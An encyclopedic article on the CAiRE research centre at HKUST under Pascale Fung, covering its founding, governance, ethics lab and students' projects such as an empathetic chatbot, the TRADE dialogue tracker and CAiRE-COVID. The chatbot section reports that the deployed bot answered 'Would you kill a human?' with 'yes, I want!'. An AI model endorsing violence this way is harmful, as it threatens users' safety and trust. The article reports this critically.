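# The Center for Artificial Intelligence Research (CAiRE) at HKUST under Pascale Fung

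## What is CAiRE, and why did HKUST found it in 2018?

The Center for Artificial Intelligence Research (CAiRE) is an interdisciplinary research centre at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST). The university launched it on 21 September 2018 so that engineers who build AI would work with colleagues who study its mathematics, markets and effects on society. Its founding director was Pascale Fung, a professor of electronic and computer engineering who had spent her career on programs that process human speech and text. Fung says she held the post from 2018 to 2024.

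HKUST is a public university on Hong Kong's Clear Water Bay peninsula. It opened in 1991 and teaches in English. In 2018 it had four schools (engineering, science, business and management, and humanities and social science), and CAiRE was meant to draw on all of them.

### Fung's work before CAiRE

Fung comes from Shanghai, where her parents were professional artists, and earned her doctorate in computer science at Columbia University in 1997. She worked or studied at Bell Labs, BBN, the LIMSI laboratory in France, and Kyoto University. Her field is natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with written and spoken language. Her thesis was on finding translations automatically by comparing how words are distributed across texts in two languages.

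This work was based at HKUST's Human Language Technology Center (HLTC), a group of seven faculty members from electrical engineering and computer science. Fung describes herself as a co-founder, while CogX's speaker biography *De Kai* credits the founding to her colleague Dekai Wu. HLTC lists both among the seven. The group's hardest goal was to translate phone calls in both directions between English and Chinese, such as one in which a man on a noisy street in the business district arranges a meeting with a Chinese-speaking client in hesitant, half-swallowed English.

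A system like that needs a language model, a program that learns from text to predict words. HLTC's models at the time were mostly n-grams, which predict the next word from the few words just before it. In "which place didja wanna meet at", an n-gram model cannot easily predict that the sentence ends after "meet at", because "which place" is too far back for the model to use. HLTC planned to measure how much information such distant words carry before building anything more elaborate.

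Some of the research became products. According to HKUST's *Empathetic Robots Built to Detect Human Emotions*, Fung's team invented the first multilingual voice search engine and the first Mandarin voice assistant on smartphones. HKUST made these claims about its own professor in a notice celebrating an award to her.

By 2015 Fung was working on emotion in dialogue systems, programs that converse with people to complete a task or to chat. *Towards Empathetic Human-Robot Interactions* (Fung, Bertero and colleagues, 2016) described a prototype called "Zara the Supergirl", a cartoon character on a screen. The software first guessed the user's gender and ethnicity from a webcam image and used the guess to pick a language. It then asked personal questions, about an earliest memory or a last vacation, and analysed the sentiment of the words and the emotion in the voice. If the user told a sad childhood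 story, Zara frowned and expressed sympathy. After about five minutes, Zara guessed which of the sixteen Myers-Briggs personality types the user belonged to.

To train Zara to guess personality types, the team asked a group of users to answer Zara's questions and also the standard Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which has about 70 items and takes half an hour. The team treated the questionnaire's result as the right answer, so Zara could at best be a quicker version of the questionnaire, with whatever faults that has. Between September and December 2015 the team recorded 184 responses. In about a quarter of them, the user said something Zara had trouble handling, most often by avoiding the topic. Zara responded to repeated abuse by expressing concern about the user's stress level and then asking for an apology.

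Fung and colleagues described this fairly carefully, saying that Zara's responses "mimic empathy". But a program that guesses a stranger's ethnicity from a webcam and chooses a language accordingly shows why someone building such systems might want to work with ethicists.

### The launch

Wei Shyy, HKUST's president, and Fung unveiled the plaque before more than 60 senior managers and professionals. HKUST named JP Morgan, Goldman Sachs, HSBC, China Construction Bank International, Alibaba and Baidu among the companies present. Shyy said that AI and data science were a strategic focus for the university, which could help advance the technology and address the security, privacy and ethical problems it raised. Fung argued that HKUST already had experts in speech, computer vision and machine learning, as well as in public policy and the humanities.

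Two guests discussed the plan's social aims, according to the South China Morning Post's *Trilingual Hong Kong perfectly placed for artificial intelligence innovation*. Wendell Wallach, a bioethics scholar at Yale University, said the centre should bring people together to serve human needs. Baidu sent Luke Huan Jun, the principal scientist at its big data lab, who said the plan matched the company's values and that Baidu was happy to work with CAiRE on "socially responsible AI".

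Fung also argued at the launch that because people in Hong Kong use English, Mandarin and Cantonese, the city could develop AI for both English-speaking and Chinese-speaking markets and become a leading innovation centre by 2030. "AI cannot be just western style and it's certainly not just Chinese style," she said.

HLTC's earlier work supports part of this. The group had called spoken Cantonese a "very sparsely-researched area" in which Hong Kong had a comparative advantage, and it planned to collect recordings because Cantonese speech databases were lacking. It had also found that the city's languages make speech recognition harder. Hong Kong speakers drop English words into Cantonese sentences, and HLTC expected a recogniser trained on American or British speakers to do badly on local English. Trilingual staff can spot and test for such problems, but they don't by themselves supply the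 thousands of hours of transcribed speech a recogniser needs. The advantage looks strongest for Cantonese and mixed speech, and weaker for English and Mandarin, because much larger countries have both the speakers and the companies.

Funding for AI was growing in Hong Kong at the time. By March 2018, the budget had set aside HK$10 billion for two research clusters, one on healthcare and one on AI and robotics. Outside institutions would work with local universities in these clusters, according to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ22*, a written reply to a legislator that also gives the budget figure. The day before CAiRE's launch, Hong Kong and Beijing officials agreed to explore a joint research funding scheme. In their reported remarks, neither Shyy nor Fung cited these plans as a reason for founding CAiRE, though they may have helped. Fung complained that Hong Kong approved grants more slowly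 than the mainland or Singapore, and said the government should act "like a catalyst".

### Was it the first?

HKUST called CAiRE "the first such center among local universities", a claim that depends on what "such" means, because HKUST already had AI laboratories. It opened one with the messaging company WeChat in November 2015 (HKUST, 2015), under Qiang Yang, who had set up Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab in 2012. It also agreed on a computer vision laboratory with the face-recognition company Megvii, in 2017 according to HKUST's *News & Stories*. Each was a technical laboratory with a single company. HKUST described the Megvii laboratory as covering areas such as image recognition and 3D reconstruction, along with internships and jobs for students.

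Outside the universities, Alibaba, the AI company SenseTime and the city's Science Park launched the Hong Kong AI Lab, an accelerator for start-ups, in May 2018. Mao (2018) reported in *Hong Kong establishes AI lab to promote tech, innovation* that the lab would take six to ten firms at a time and give each up to US$100,000. It did not begin operating until October, a few weeks after CAiRE's launch.

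Hong Kong's other large universities started comparable initiatives later. The University of Hong Kong announced an AI partnership with Tsinghua University in November 2018 (South China Morning Post, *University of Hong Kong to partner with Tsinghua University in Beijing*). The Chinese University of Hong Kong inaugurated its Interdisciplinary Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in September 2021 (CUHK, 2021). The university had strong AI research long before that, including a face-recognition system that the government singled out for its 99.15 per cent accuracy in 2014.

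CAiRE seems to have been the first university centre in Hong Kong to bring together engineering, business, policy and ethics, although Hong Kong universities, including HKUST, already had AI laboratories. The HKUST School of Engineering's headline, "All-Around AI-Focused Research Center", is therefore more accurate than a claim that CAiRE was the first AI laboratory.

### What "human-centric" meant

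CAiRE's stated mission was "human-centric" AI research for the betterment of humanity and society. The phrase appears beside Fung's name in the list of organisations that signed the Montreal Declaration, a statement of principles for responsible AI (Montreal Declaration's *The organizations and companies that signed the declaration*). The centre's founding programme did not define the term, but much of its meaning can be found in Fung's earlier writing.

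In the 2016 paper on Zara, Fung and colleagues argued that the public misunderstands what AI is for. People assume that researchers want to imitate humans, infer that a good enough imitation would also want power, and so fear a takeover. Fung and colleagues called this fear irrational because the aim "has always been to help humans", for instance with robot companions that improve the health of old people or teach the young. On this view, the makers of a human-centric machine judge it by what it does for its users, and recognising users' emotions is part of serving them.

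The argument addresses only the fear that AI will have humanlike desires. Many researchers who fear losing control of AI worry instead about a very capable system that pursues a badly chosen goal, which its builders' good intentions don't rule out. At the launch, Fung gave a different reason for putting safety beside engineering. She spoke of "near-term social issues" of safety, transparency and security, and warned of dire consequences if researchers did not start to work on AI for the benefit of people. She said that AI affects humans directly, unlike earlier generations of technology. That contrast is doubtful, since medicines and cars affect people directly too, but her conclusion doesn't depend on it. If a technology will soon be used in banking, medicine and law, it is easier to study its harms while engineers are still designing it.

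"Human-centric" research also needed people from outside engineering. Engineers can measure whether a program recognises a word, but people who study law, ethics or economics should also help answer whether a bank should let the program decide on a loan. HKUST had some of them on the same campus.

### The founding programme

CAiRE's *Introduction* set out five areas of research, mostly in the future tense.

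1. Core AI technologies, including machine learning, speech processing, natural language understanding and machine translation. This was ground that Fung and HLTC already covered.
2. Applied systems in robotics, data analytics, sustainability, healthcare and the creative arts, to be built with other institutes. Tim Cheng, HKUST's dean of engineering, proposed one such use around the time of the launch: AI that analyses medical images to help doctors with diagnosis. He said officials would first have to open up patient data to researchers, and suggested removing individual identities from it.
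3. Quantitative measures of AI's benefits, safety, transparency and security, and technical solutions to go with them. The programme named no particular measure. For a speech recogniser, one might compare error rates between accents, which would turn a complaint about unfairness into a number that engineers can try to bring down.
4. Policy and governance. Here Fung had outside connections to build on. She had belonged to the World Economic Forum's expert councils since 2016 and to the Partnership on AI, a body that brings companies, universities and charities together on responsible AI, since 2017.
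5. Curriculum and ethics education for AI researchers and engineers, as a subject of research as well as teaching.

The third and fifth areas set the programme apart from the company laboratories. They were also the hardest to staff from an engineering department, and CAiRE looked to all four schools for the teaching.

| School | Subjects in the CAiRE curriculum |
|---|---|
| Engineering | Machine learning and deep learning, computer vision, pattern recognition, speech and language, data analytics, bioinformatics, financial engineering, stochastic processes |
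| Science | Mathematics and statistics, mathematical models of deep learning |
| Business and management | Financial technology, risk analysis, market analytics, jobs, economic impact |
| Humanities and social science | Ethics, social impact, comparative philosophy |

CAiRE described this as a mix of existing and new courses but did not say which were new. Most of the engineering subjects were standard for the field. The clearest statement of something new was that CAiRE hoped to offer AI engineering students courses on ethics and more social science, such as Quantitative Social Analysis and Social Statistics. HKUST also said at the launch that the centre was "planning" ethics courses on top of the standard AI curriculum.

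CAiRE also envisioned partnerships with the University of Hong Kong and the Chinese University, with Berkeley, MIT and Columbia in the United States, and with universities in France and Italy. Fung had studied at Columbia and in France. Within HKUST, the centre was to work with the institutes for big data and robotics, among others. It also meant to pass on research in fields from financial technology to design and art through industrial partners.

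It is hard to tell how firm CAiRE's links with companies were in 2018. Consultancy.asia's *Sia Partners joins university AI research centre in Hong Kong as partner* (2018), a trade-press report from that October, listed Alibaba, Tencent, Goldman Sachs, HSBC, J.P. Morgan, the ride-hailing company DiDi and the consultancy Sia Partners as "founding partners". HKUST's announcement mentioned several of these companies, but only as guests at the ceremony, and did not mention Tencent, DiDi or Sia Partners. The trade report did not mention any sums of money or joint projects.

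## How was the centre organised, and what is its standing now?

The professors who ran CAiRE all had posts in existing HKUST departments. Fung directed the centre with two associate directors. It also had an executive committee of deans and professors, and a twelve-member advisory board whose members nearly all came from outside the university. Fung stopped being director in 2024. HKUST does not seem to have announced a successor, but CAiRE still exists, at least formally, and its AI Ethics and Governance Lab is active.

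### Where CAiRE sat in the university

CAiRE's *Leadership* describes the centre as "on top of all four schools". The phrase goes back to a speaker biography, Privacy Conference 2018's *Pascale Fung*. But HKUST's *Research Infrastructure* also lists CAiRE among the School of Engineering's own research centres, next to centres for display research, slope safety and water technology.

CAiRE can be both "on top of all four schools" and on the School of Engineering's list of centres. The phrase describes where its members come from, and a school can list a centre that has members from elsewhere. The engineering list also includes the Center for Aging Science, whose director is an associate dean of humanities and social science, according to CAiRE. So being listed doesn't show that the School of Engineering owns or funds a centre.

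In practice CAiRE leaned towards engineering. Fung and one associate director, Qifeng Chen, each belonged to both the computer science and electronic engineering departments. The other associate director, Kellee Tsai, was dean of humanities and social science. However, the menu of that school's website, as seen on HKUST's *Dean Kellee Tsai interviewed by The Innovator on AI ethics* (2023), does not include CAiRE among its three research centres, which are for Chinese linguistics, South China and global China.

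CAiRE was also meant to draw on HKUST's existing institutes, so a professor could belong to a department, an institute and CAiRE at once, as Fung did. This makes it hard to say which research was CAiRE's, because a member might well have written the same paper without the centre.

### The associate directors and the executive committee

Tsai is a political scientist who studies private business and informal finance in China and India. She came to HKUST from Johns Hopkins University in 2013 and became dean in July 2018, two months before CAiRE's launch. By May 2023 she was also the founding director of CAiRE's ethics lab, according to The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*.

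Chen was an assistant professor who had finished a doctorate at Stanford in 2017. *MIT Technology Review* named him one of its 35 innovators under 35 in China the following year. He was also associate director of HKUST's centre for autonomous driving.

According to the posts CAiRE lists, the executive committee's members, about twenty in all, included the deans of engineering and science, associate deans from the other two schools, the heads of Fung's two departments, and the directors of the big data and robotics institutes. Most of the others were professors of computer science, electronic engineering, mathematics or life science. All four schools had members on the committee, but the business school and the school of humanities and social science had only one each. One member headed a unit at HKUST's newer Guangzhou campus, so this is not the committee's 2018 membership.

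People in these posts could have helped CAiRE start courses or share staff between departments. It's unclear whether they did, or how often they met. CAiRE does not appear to have published minutes, decisions or annual reports.

### The advisory board

CAiRE's *Advisory Board* has twelve names.

| Member | Position given by CAiRE |
|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Chief AI scientist at Meta, professor at New York University, winner of the 2018 Turing Award |
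| Kai-Fu Lee | Chief executive of Sinovation Ventures, former president of Google China |
| Francesca Rossi | Research scientist at IBM, board member of the Partnership on AI |
| Stuart Russell | Professor of computer science at Berkeley |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Former technical lead for responsible AI at Facebook, board member of the Partnership on AI |
| Xu Bing | Professor at the Central Academy of Fine Arts in Beijing |
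| Hiroaki Kitano | Chief executive of Sony Computer Science Laboratories |
| Wendell Wallach | Yale scholar and author on machine ethics |
| Haifeng Wang | Chief technology officer of Baidu |
| Amir Banefatemi | Investor, general manager at the XPRIZE competition |
| Qiang Yang | Professor of computer science at HKUST |
| Louis Chow | Director of a Hong Kong cancer research organisation |

These positions date from after Facebook became Meta in 2021, and some are now out of date.

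The board was eminent and fairly varied, with an artist and a cancer specialist as well as computer scientists. Five members worked for companies that build or invest in AI: LeCun, Lee, Rossi, Kitano and Wang. Their ties could have helped CAiRE pass its research on to industry, but they were awkward for a centre that also meant to study how governments should regulate such companies.

There are few signs of what the board did. Wallach spoke at the launch and LeCun at a CAiRE symposium in 2023, but experts often speak at events without advising the host. CAiRE does not seem to have published any record of the board meeting or making recommendations. The list of members is good evidence that Fung was well connected, but much weaker evidence that they shaped the centre's research.

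### Money

HKUST does not seem to have published a budget for CAiRE or said how much any outside partner contributed. The text of HKUST's launch announcement mentions companies only as guests, but its photo captions describe Alibaba, Baidu, Goldman Sachs, HSBC, the electronics company 3 Nod and the Central Academy of Fine Arts each as "a business partner of CAiRE". Since an art academy is an unusual business partner, the term may have covered any organisation interested in working with the centre.

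The amount of one grant to CAiRE members is public. HKUST (2023) reported in a newsletter that Tsai and two colleagues from public policy, Masaru Yarime and Kira Matus, won HK$1 million (about US$129,000) from an internal HKUST scheme to compare how Eastern and Western countries approach AI ethics and governance. The money was for that project, so it is a poor guide to the centre's total budget.

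### Memberships and events

CAiRE represented HKUST in the Partnership on AI. Tsai told The Innovator that CAiRE was the first Asian partner to join, and that this mattered because English-speaking countries dominate prominent discussion of AI governance while Asia produces much of the technology.

The claim needs a small correction, since Fung's membership dates from 2017 and CAiRE opened in 2018. HKUST probably joined through Fung's department, electronic and computer engineering, and CAiRE took over the membership later. The department's name is still in the web address of Partnership on AI's *Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research (CAiRE)*. The entry is on the Partnership's old website, so it doesn't show whether HKUST is still a member.

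Fung also signed the Montreal Declaration for CAiRE, as its director, which did not commit the centre to any particular project.

The link with the Central Academy of Fine Arts lasted longer than most. Wenchao Zhang represented the academy at the 2018 launch, and Xu Bing joined the advisory board. A delegation from the academy later visited CAiRE, according to an item dated 16 June in CAiRE's *News & Events* (2023). Fung presented the centre's structure and projects, and the visitors "expressed interest" in joint research, a modest result for a relationship nearly five years old. Fung had a closer personal tie as a visiting professor at the academy, and she describes working with it on AI-generated art in *Pascale Fung*.

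CAiRE's largest documented event after the launch was "AI New Horizons", a one-day symposium at the Asia Society's Hong Kong centre on 18 November 2023. CAiRE listed fifteen speakers, including LeCun, Fung, Kathleen McKeown of Columbia University, Gao Wen of the Pengcheng Laboratory, and senior researchers or executives from ByteDance, Alibaba Cloud and China Mobile. Five other Hong Kong universities sent speakers, but not the University of Hong Kong or the Chinese University, the two local universities CAiRE had named as future partners.

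The symposium brought American and Chinese AI researchers together in Hong Kong, much as Fung had hoped in 2018, but it was less successful at mixing disciplines. The speakers came from computing, data science and the technology industry, with the main exception of Looi Chee Kit, a professor of education. None of them held a post in philosophy, law or social science, although CAiRE had its own ethics lab by then.

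### The end of Fung's directorship

Fung was already working with large AI companies while running CAiRE. According to HKUST's *Professor Pascale Fung*, she was a consultant on responsible AI at Meta in 2022 and a visiting researcher at Google in 2023.

That profile lists Fung as "Director" at the top, but further down it gives the dates of the post as 2018 to 2024. Fung's personal website gives the same dates. However, CAiRE still described Fung as director in June 2025, as did the conference AI Week in May 2026, on its page *Pascale Fung*.

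The most likely explanation is that nobody updated the old biographies. CAiRE's biography of Fung opens with the same sentences as her biography from the 2018 privacy conference. Fung's own dates are more specific and fit the jobs that followed, so 2024 is probably right. Neither profile gives a month or a reason.

After CAiRE, Fung became a senior director of AI research at FAIR, Meta's fundamental research laboratory. Rise of AI's *Pascale Fung, PhD* describes the job as leading research on AI agents and on "physical and mental world modeling". A world model is a program's internal representation of its surroundings, which it can use to predict what will happen next. Agents need something like this to plan, because they have to estimate an action's results before taking it.

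Fung then co-founded AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence) and is its chief research and innovation officer, according to the World Economic Forum's *Pascale Fung*. The company develops world models and had raised $1.03 billion by March 2026. It is LeCun's company, so Fung continued to work with a member of CAiRE's advisory board after she left as director. She remains a chair professor at HKUST.

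Tsai has also left and is now a dean at Northeastern University in the United States. Of the three people who led CAiRE, only Chen might still be in post, but the leadership page is too out of date to confirm this.

### The AI Ethics and Governance Lab

Most of the evidence that CAiRE is still active comes from the lab Tsai founded. The lab existed by May 2023 and was the only one named in the website's menu that June.

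Tsai told The Innovator that leading Chinese engineers read English and follow the Western debate on AI ethics, but that most English speakers don't know about the debate in China. The lab's researchers compiled a database of national AI strategies and principles, and were looking at documents in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They found that fairness, transparency, accountability, safety and privacy kept recurring. Many Chinese documents also included solidarity, harmony and sustainability, whereas English ones were mostly meant to prevent harm.

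Governments that endorse the same principles can still disagree about how to apply them. Two governments might both endorse privacy, for example, but disagree about whether the police may use face recognition. Tsai seems to have been well aware of this. She said that there were already plenty of high-level principles and that the next step was to put them into practice. Her example was China's draft rules on generative AI, which restricted the use of personal data in training but set a fine of only $1,400 to $14,500 for breaking that rule. She also wanted to compare AI companies' stated principles with what they do.

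Tsai thought Hong Kong was a good place for these conversations, partly because some Chinese participants were uncomfortable about travelling to the United States. This is a more practical version of Fung's 2018 argument about a trilingual city. It depends on both sides being willing to come to Hong Kong, which is a matter of politics as well as language.

The lab's directors are now two HKUST professors, the cognitive scientist Janet Hsiao and Yarime, who works on public policy and new technologies. CAiRE's *AI Ethics and Governance Lab* lists ten core members and eight affiliated ones, including Tsai. They come from computer science, business, social science, philosophy and public policy, and a few work at other universities. Neither Fung nor Chen is among them. Engineers are a minority, so the lab's membership is closer to what CAiRE promised in 2018 than the centre's executive committee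 was.

The lab has continued to work since Fung's directorship. In November 2024 Hsiao gave a seminar on explainable AI, which aims to show people why a program produced a particular answer. According to HKUST's *Explainable AI and its role in AI governance* (2024), the talk would cover a framework developed at the lab. Explanations matter for governance because regulators or customers can't easily challenge a program's decision that nobody can explain.

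CAiRE also lists publications from 2026, including a proposal for "AI risk bonds" (a market-based way of handling liability) and a benchmark for the safety of chatbots that talk to elderly people. Some of the other papers are about video editing and 3D generation, with no obvious connection to ethics. The list seems to cover whatever the members publish, so its length overstates the lab's own output. Someone is clearly keeping it up to date, whereas the newest item on CAiRE's home page in August 2026 was still the symposium of November 2023.

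### HKUST's newer AI institutes

The School of Engineering still listed CAiRE in July 2026, so HKUST has probably not closed it. But the university has put much of its public AI effort into newer bodies.

The most prominent is the Von Neumann Institute, which HKUST launched on 9 May 2025, a date given in Asia Education Review's *Hong Kong introduced bay area's first industry-focused AI research institute* (2025). Its director is Jia Jiaya, a computer vision researcher who founded the AI company SmartMore. SmartMore helped to establish the institute under an agreement with the Hong Kong Investment Corporation, a government-owned investor. According to HKUST, the institute will work on:

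- AI systems that handle text, images and audio together
- more reliable logical reasoning
- robots that move and interact like humans
- 3D virtual environments
- large models for healthcare

HKUST also said the institute planned to train more than 100 doctoral students.

The HKUST Von Neumann Institute's plans overlap with CAiRE's in core AI, robotics and medicine, but include nothing comparable to CAiRE's programme on policy and ethics education. The institute's named backers and training target are also more concrete than anything HKUST announced for CAiRE in 2018. HKUST's announcement of the institute did not mention CAiRE or describe the institute as its replacement. The two share at least one researcher, Hao Chen, who works on medical AI and is both on the institute's faculty and a core member of CAiRE's ethics lab.

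The Hong Kong Generative AI Research and Development Center (HKGAI) is closer to Fung's field of language. It belongs to InnoHK, a government programme of research centres, and its director is HKUST's provost, Guo Yike, according to HKUST. Guo spoke at CAiRE's 2023 symposium. HKGAI is developing open-source models, including a large language model for Hong Kong and a document-processing assistant called HKPilot, according to the Digital Policy Office (2025). The government wants the city to have its own models, so HKGAI has a narrower and more practical job than CAiRE had.

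Other HKUST groups have taken up the social side of AI. In May 2025 the university opened a centre to study how AI and robots disrupt business, according to RTHK's *HKUST to research AI impact on business* (2025). That November its Academy of Interdisciplinary Studies and Media Intelligence Research Center held a forum on generative AI governance and culture, which HKUST (2025) said brought together more than 30 officials, scholars and others. In 2018 CAiRE would have been the obvious host for such an event. Yarime, who co-directs CAiRE's lab, moderated one of the discussions, according to the HKUST MIRC programme.

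## Who were its students and postdocs, and what did they build from 2018 to 2021?

Most people who published under CAiRE's name in its first three years seem to have been graduate students in Fung's research group. The five whose theses or biographies give a department all studied electronic and computer engineering. The group built an empathetic chatbot, a program that tracks what a customer wants, a question-answering tool for COVID-19 research and a set of tests for Indonesian. All of this work was in natural language processing, which was only one part of CAiRE's founding programme.

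### The early cohort

The students' theses are the best guide to who was in the group. Chien-Sheng Wu, who first worked with Fung as an exchange student, finished a research master's degree in June 2019. Wu (2019) thanked Andrea Madotto, Peng Xu, Genta Winata, Nayeon Lee, Zhaojiang Lin and Jamin Shin as "lab friends" in *Learning to Memorize in Neural Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*. Winata (2021) named many of the same people in *Multilingual Transfer Learning for Code-Switched Language and Speech Neural Modeling*, as did Liu (2022) in *Effective Transfer Learning for Low-Resource Natural Language Understanding*. Fung supervised all three theses, and Qifeng Chen, CAiRE's associate director, examined them.

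| Name | Status | Work in this period |
|---|---|---|
| Chien-Sheng Wu | Master's (MPhil), 2019 | Dialogue systems that complete tasks |
| Genta Winata | PhD, April 2021 | Speech and text that mix languages |
| Andrea Madotto | PhD, August 2021 | Controlling what chatbots say |
| Zihan Liu | PhD, August 2022 | Low-resource languages |
| Zhaojiang Lin | PhD candidate | Empathetic chatbot |
| Peng Xu | Probably a student | Emotion in text, empathetic chatbot |
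| Dan Su | Probably a student | Question answering |
| Yan Xu | Probably a student | COVID-19 question answering |
| Jamin Shin | Unclear | Empathetic chatbot |
| Nayeon Lee | Unclear | Fact-checking |

The title page of Madotto's *Taming the Beast* (2021) gives the same department, as does Lin's biography on the conference-video site Underline. Peng Xu, Dan Su and Yan Xu were probably students too, since they signed papers with the same type of university email address as Lin and Winata, while Fung used a departmental one. It's unclear who the postdocs were, but some may be among the colleagues the students thanked without giving job titles.

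Several students worked at American technology companies before finishing their degrees. Wu and Winata interned at the software company Salesforce, and Liu at the chip maker NVIDIA. Madotto worked at Uber in 2019 and Meta in 2020, and in January 2022 became a research scientist at FAIR, the Meta laboratory that Fung later joined.

### What a CAiRE affiliation meant

Although the centre drew on four schools, Liu described being a member of "the CAiRE research lab", and the papers fit that description. Two of the group's best-documented projects, the chatbot and the COVID-19 tool, have ten authors between them besides Fung, all of whom gave CAiRE as their affiliation. Winata was one of the ten and thanked the other nine as colleagues or collaborators. A CAiRE affiliation on an early language paper therefore usually indicates Fung's research group and is little evidence of work by the professors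 on the centre's executive committee.

The affiliation is a poor way to count the group's work, though. The same students listed only HKUST on other papers, and they released the code for the COVID-19 tool under the name of HLTC, Fung's older centre. Some authors, including Fung, also listed the company EMOS Technologies.

CAiRE had some links to other fields, but they fell well short of the mix of disciplines it had planned. Liu thanked the neuroscientist Nancy Ip for a chance to work on biomedical text, and mentioned a project on detecting Alzheimer's disease led by another student, Samuel Cahyawijaya. A professor from HKUST's humanities department helped examine Winata's thesis.

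### The chatbot named CAiRE

In 2019 the group named a chatbot CAiRE, after the centre. Fung's earlier character Zara had led users through a series of personal questions, whereas CAiRE wrote a reply to whatever the user typed. In *CAiRE*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2019) started with GPT, a language model trained on more than 7,000 unpublished books. They trained it further on PersonaChat, a collection of conversations between people playing characters, to make it better at small talk.

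They then fine-tuned it (trained it further on a narrower set of examples) with about 25,000 conversations from a dataset by Rashkin and colleagues. In each, a speaker describes a situation connected with one of 32 emotions and a listener responds. In a "joyful" example, the speaker reports a great start to the week. The listener asks whether the rest of the week will be as good, and later whether the speaker is always so positive.

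During fine-tuning, the program received a short description of its own character, the conversation so far and a possible reply. The description included the line "i am a good friend of humans". Lin and colleagues trained the program on three objectives at once:

1. Modelling the response. The program predicted each next token (a word or piece of a word) of the listener's real reply. This taught it to write.
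2. Picking the right response. The program saw the real reply and a "distractor" from another conversation, and had to tell which one belonged. This taught it to stay relevant.
3. Detecting the emotion. The program had to choose the speaker's emotion from the 32 labels. It did this from a marker placed just before the reply, and since GPT reads only from left to right, it couldn't use the reply as a clue.

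Each objective produced a loss, a number that grows when the program gives the correct answer a low probability. Training reduced a weighted sum of the three:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \mathcal{L}_L + \mathcal{L}_S + \mathcal{L}_E$$

Here the losses are for language modelling, response selection and emotion, in that order, and α sets the weight of the first.

Lin and colleagues compared the result with five models from Rashkin and colleagues. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the real reply, so lower is better. A perplexity of 13 is roughly equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. BLEU measures how many words and phrases a generated reply shares with the real one, so higher is better.

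| Model | Perplexity | Average BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained on 1.7 billion Reddit conversations | 27.96 | 5.01 |
| The same model, fine-tuned on the empathetic conversations | 21.24 | 6.27 |
| Model that also learns to classify emotion | 24.07 | 5.42 |
| Model that receives a predicted emotion as an extra word | 24.30 | 4.36 |
| Model combined with a separate emotion classifier | 19.05 | 6.83 |
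| CAiRE | 13.32 | 7.03 |

CAiRE also identified the emotion correctly 51.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent for random guessing. Lin and colleagues called this result state of the art, but they gave no emotion scores for the other models.

The three objectives may not explain much of CAiRE's lead, since GPT itself could account for most of it. Lin and colleagues didn't train a version without the emotion objective, and among the older models, the one that also learned to classify emotion did worse than the one with plain fine-tuning. The gain in BLEU was small, and perplexities are hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently. They also didn't ask people whether CAiRE's replies felt empathetic, which seems like the most important test.

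Lin and colleagues put their chatbot, CAiRE, online, where more than 500 people used it in one week. Some reported alarming replies. When asked "Would you kill a human?", CAiRE could answer "yes, I want!", which showed that a program could do well on an empathy dataset and still endorse killing. Lin and colleagues blamed training data that contained no information about inappropriate behaviour. Their web page let users report a bad reply or type a better one, and they trained the chatbot to imitate the corrections. They wrote that this greatly reduced unethical replies but gave no figures. The method also left users to decide what an ethical reply was.

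The paper appeared at AAAI, a major AI conference, in 2020, according to the publication list *Zhaojiang Lin*.

### TRADE: keeping track of what a customer wants

A program that books restaurants and taxis must keep track of what the customer asks for. Wu, Madotto and colleagues (2019) built a tracker for this, called TRADE, with researchers at Salesforce and described it in *Transferable Multi-Domain State Generator for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*. TRADE recorded each request as a domain, a slot and a value, such as "restaurant, price, cheap".

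Many earlier trackers chose each value from a complete list. Such lists are hard to get when another company owns the database, and they can't easily cover every restaurant name or departure time. TRADE wrote the values itself. It first encoded the recent conversation as a series of vectors (lists of numbers). For each combination of domain and slot, a "slot gate" then decided whether the customer had given a value, had no preference or hadn't mentioned the subject. If there was a value, a generator wrote it word by word, using a mixture of two probability distributions:

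$$P_{\text{final}} = p_{\text{gen}} P_{\text{vocab}} + (1 - p_{\text{gen}}) P_{\text{history}}$$

The first distribution covers the program's vocabulary and the second covers the words in the conversation. When p_gen is close to 0, TRADE mostly copies words from the conversation, which helps with an unfamiliar restaurant name. When it is close to 1, TRADE mostly uses its vocabulary, so it can record "cheap" when the customer says "inexpensive". TRADE uses the same parameters for every domain, so examples of train destinations could also help it with taxi destinations.

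Wu and colleagues tested TRADE on MultiWOZ, a collection of 8,438 conversations between people, using five domains and 30 combinations of domain and slot. TRADE got the entire record right at 48.62 per cent of turns, compared with 36.27 per cent for GCE, the best earlier tracker in the comparison. GCE scored higher on individual slots, with 98.42 per cent to TRADE's 96.92 per cent, although Wu and colleagues claimed the best result on both measures.

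The two figures for TRADE are more compatible than they look. If errors on the 30 slots were independent, a tracker that was right 96.92 per cent of the time on each slot would get all 30 right at only about 39 per cent of turns. A customer would notice the mistakes at the other turns, so even the best tracker of 2019 was far from reliable.

The word "transferable" in TRADE's name was only partly justified. When Wu and colleagues left taxi conversations out of training, TRADE got 60.58 per cent of taxi records right, because all four taxi slots resemble train slots. When each of the other four domains was left out, it got between 11.52 and 22.37 per cent right. A few examples helped a lot in some cases. With 1 per cent of the train conversations, a version already trained on the other domains reached 59.83 per cent, against 44.24 per cent for one trained from scratch.

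Wu's thesis also described TRADE as able to "memorize the long dialogue context", but *Modeling Long Context for Task-Oriented Dialogue State Generation* (2020) reported that TRADE's accuracy on the full record fell below 22 per cent in test cases with more than 200 tokens of conversation. These made up about 27 per cent of the test cases.

### CAiRE-COVID: searching the pandemic literature

In 2020 the group applied its question-answering work to the pandemic. Researchers were publishing papers on COVID-19 faster than doctors could read them, and the Allen Institute for AI had released a collection of over 158,000 articles on coronaviruses. Su, Xu and colleagues (2020) built CAiRE-COVID, a website that took a question, found relevant passages and summarised them.

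A conventional search engine first looked for paragraphs that matched the question. Two question-answering models then marked the likely answers. One was trained on six general datasets, and the other, BioBERT, was specialised for biomedical text. The system ranked the paragraphs again by combining keyword matches with the models' confidence. Finally, it gave a summariser called BART each of the best paragraphs with the question and the marked answers, to keep the summary focused on the question. The group had no COVID-19 summaries to train on and relied on the models' general ability.

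CAiRE-COVID won one of ten tasks in a competition on the data-science site Kaggle, where medical experts helped judge hundreds of entries. For the competition, the group broke long questions into simpler ones. The public website didn't do this because the automatic methods they tried weren't good enough.

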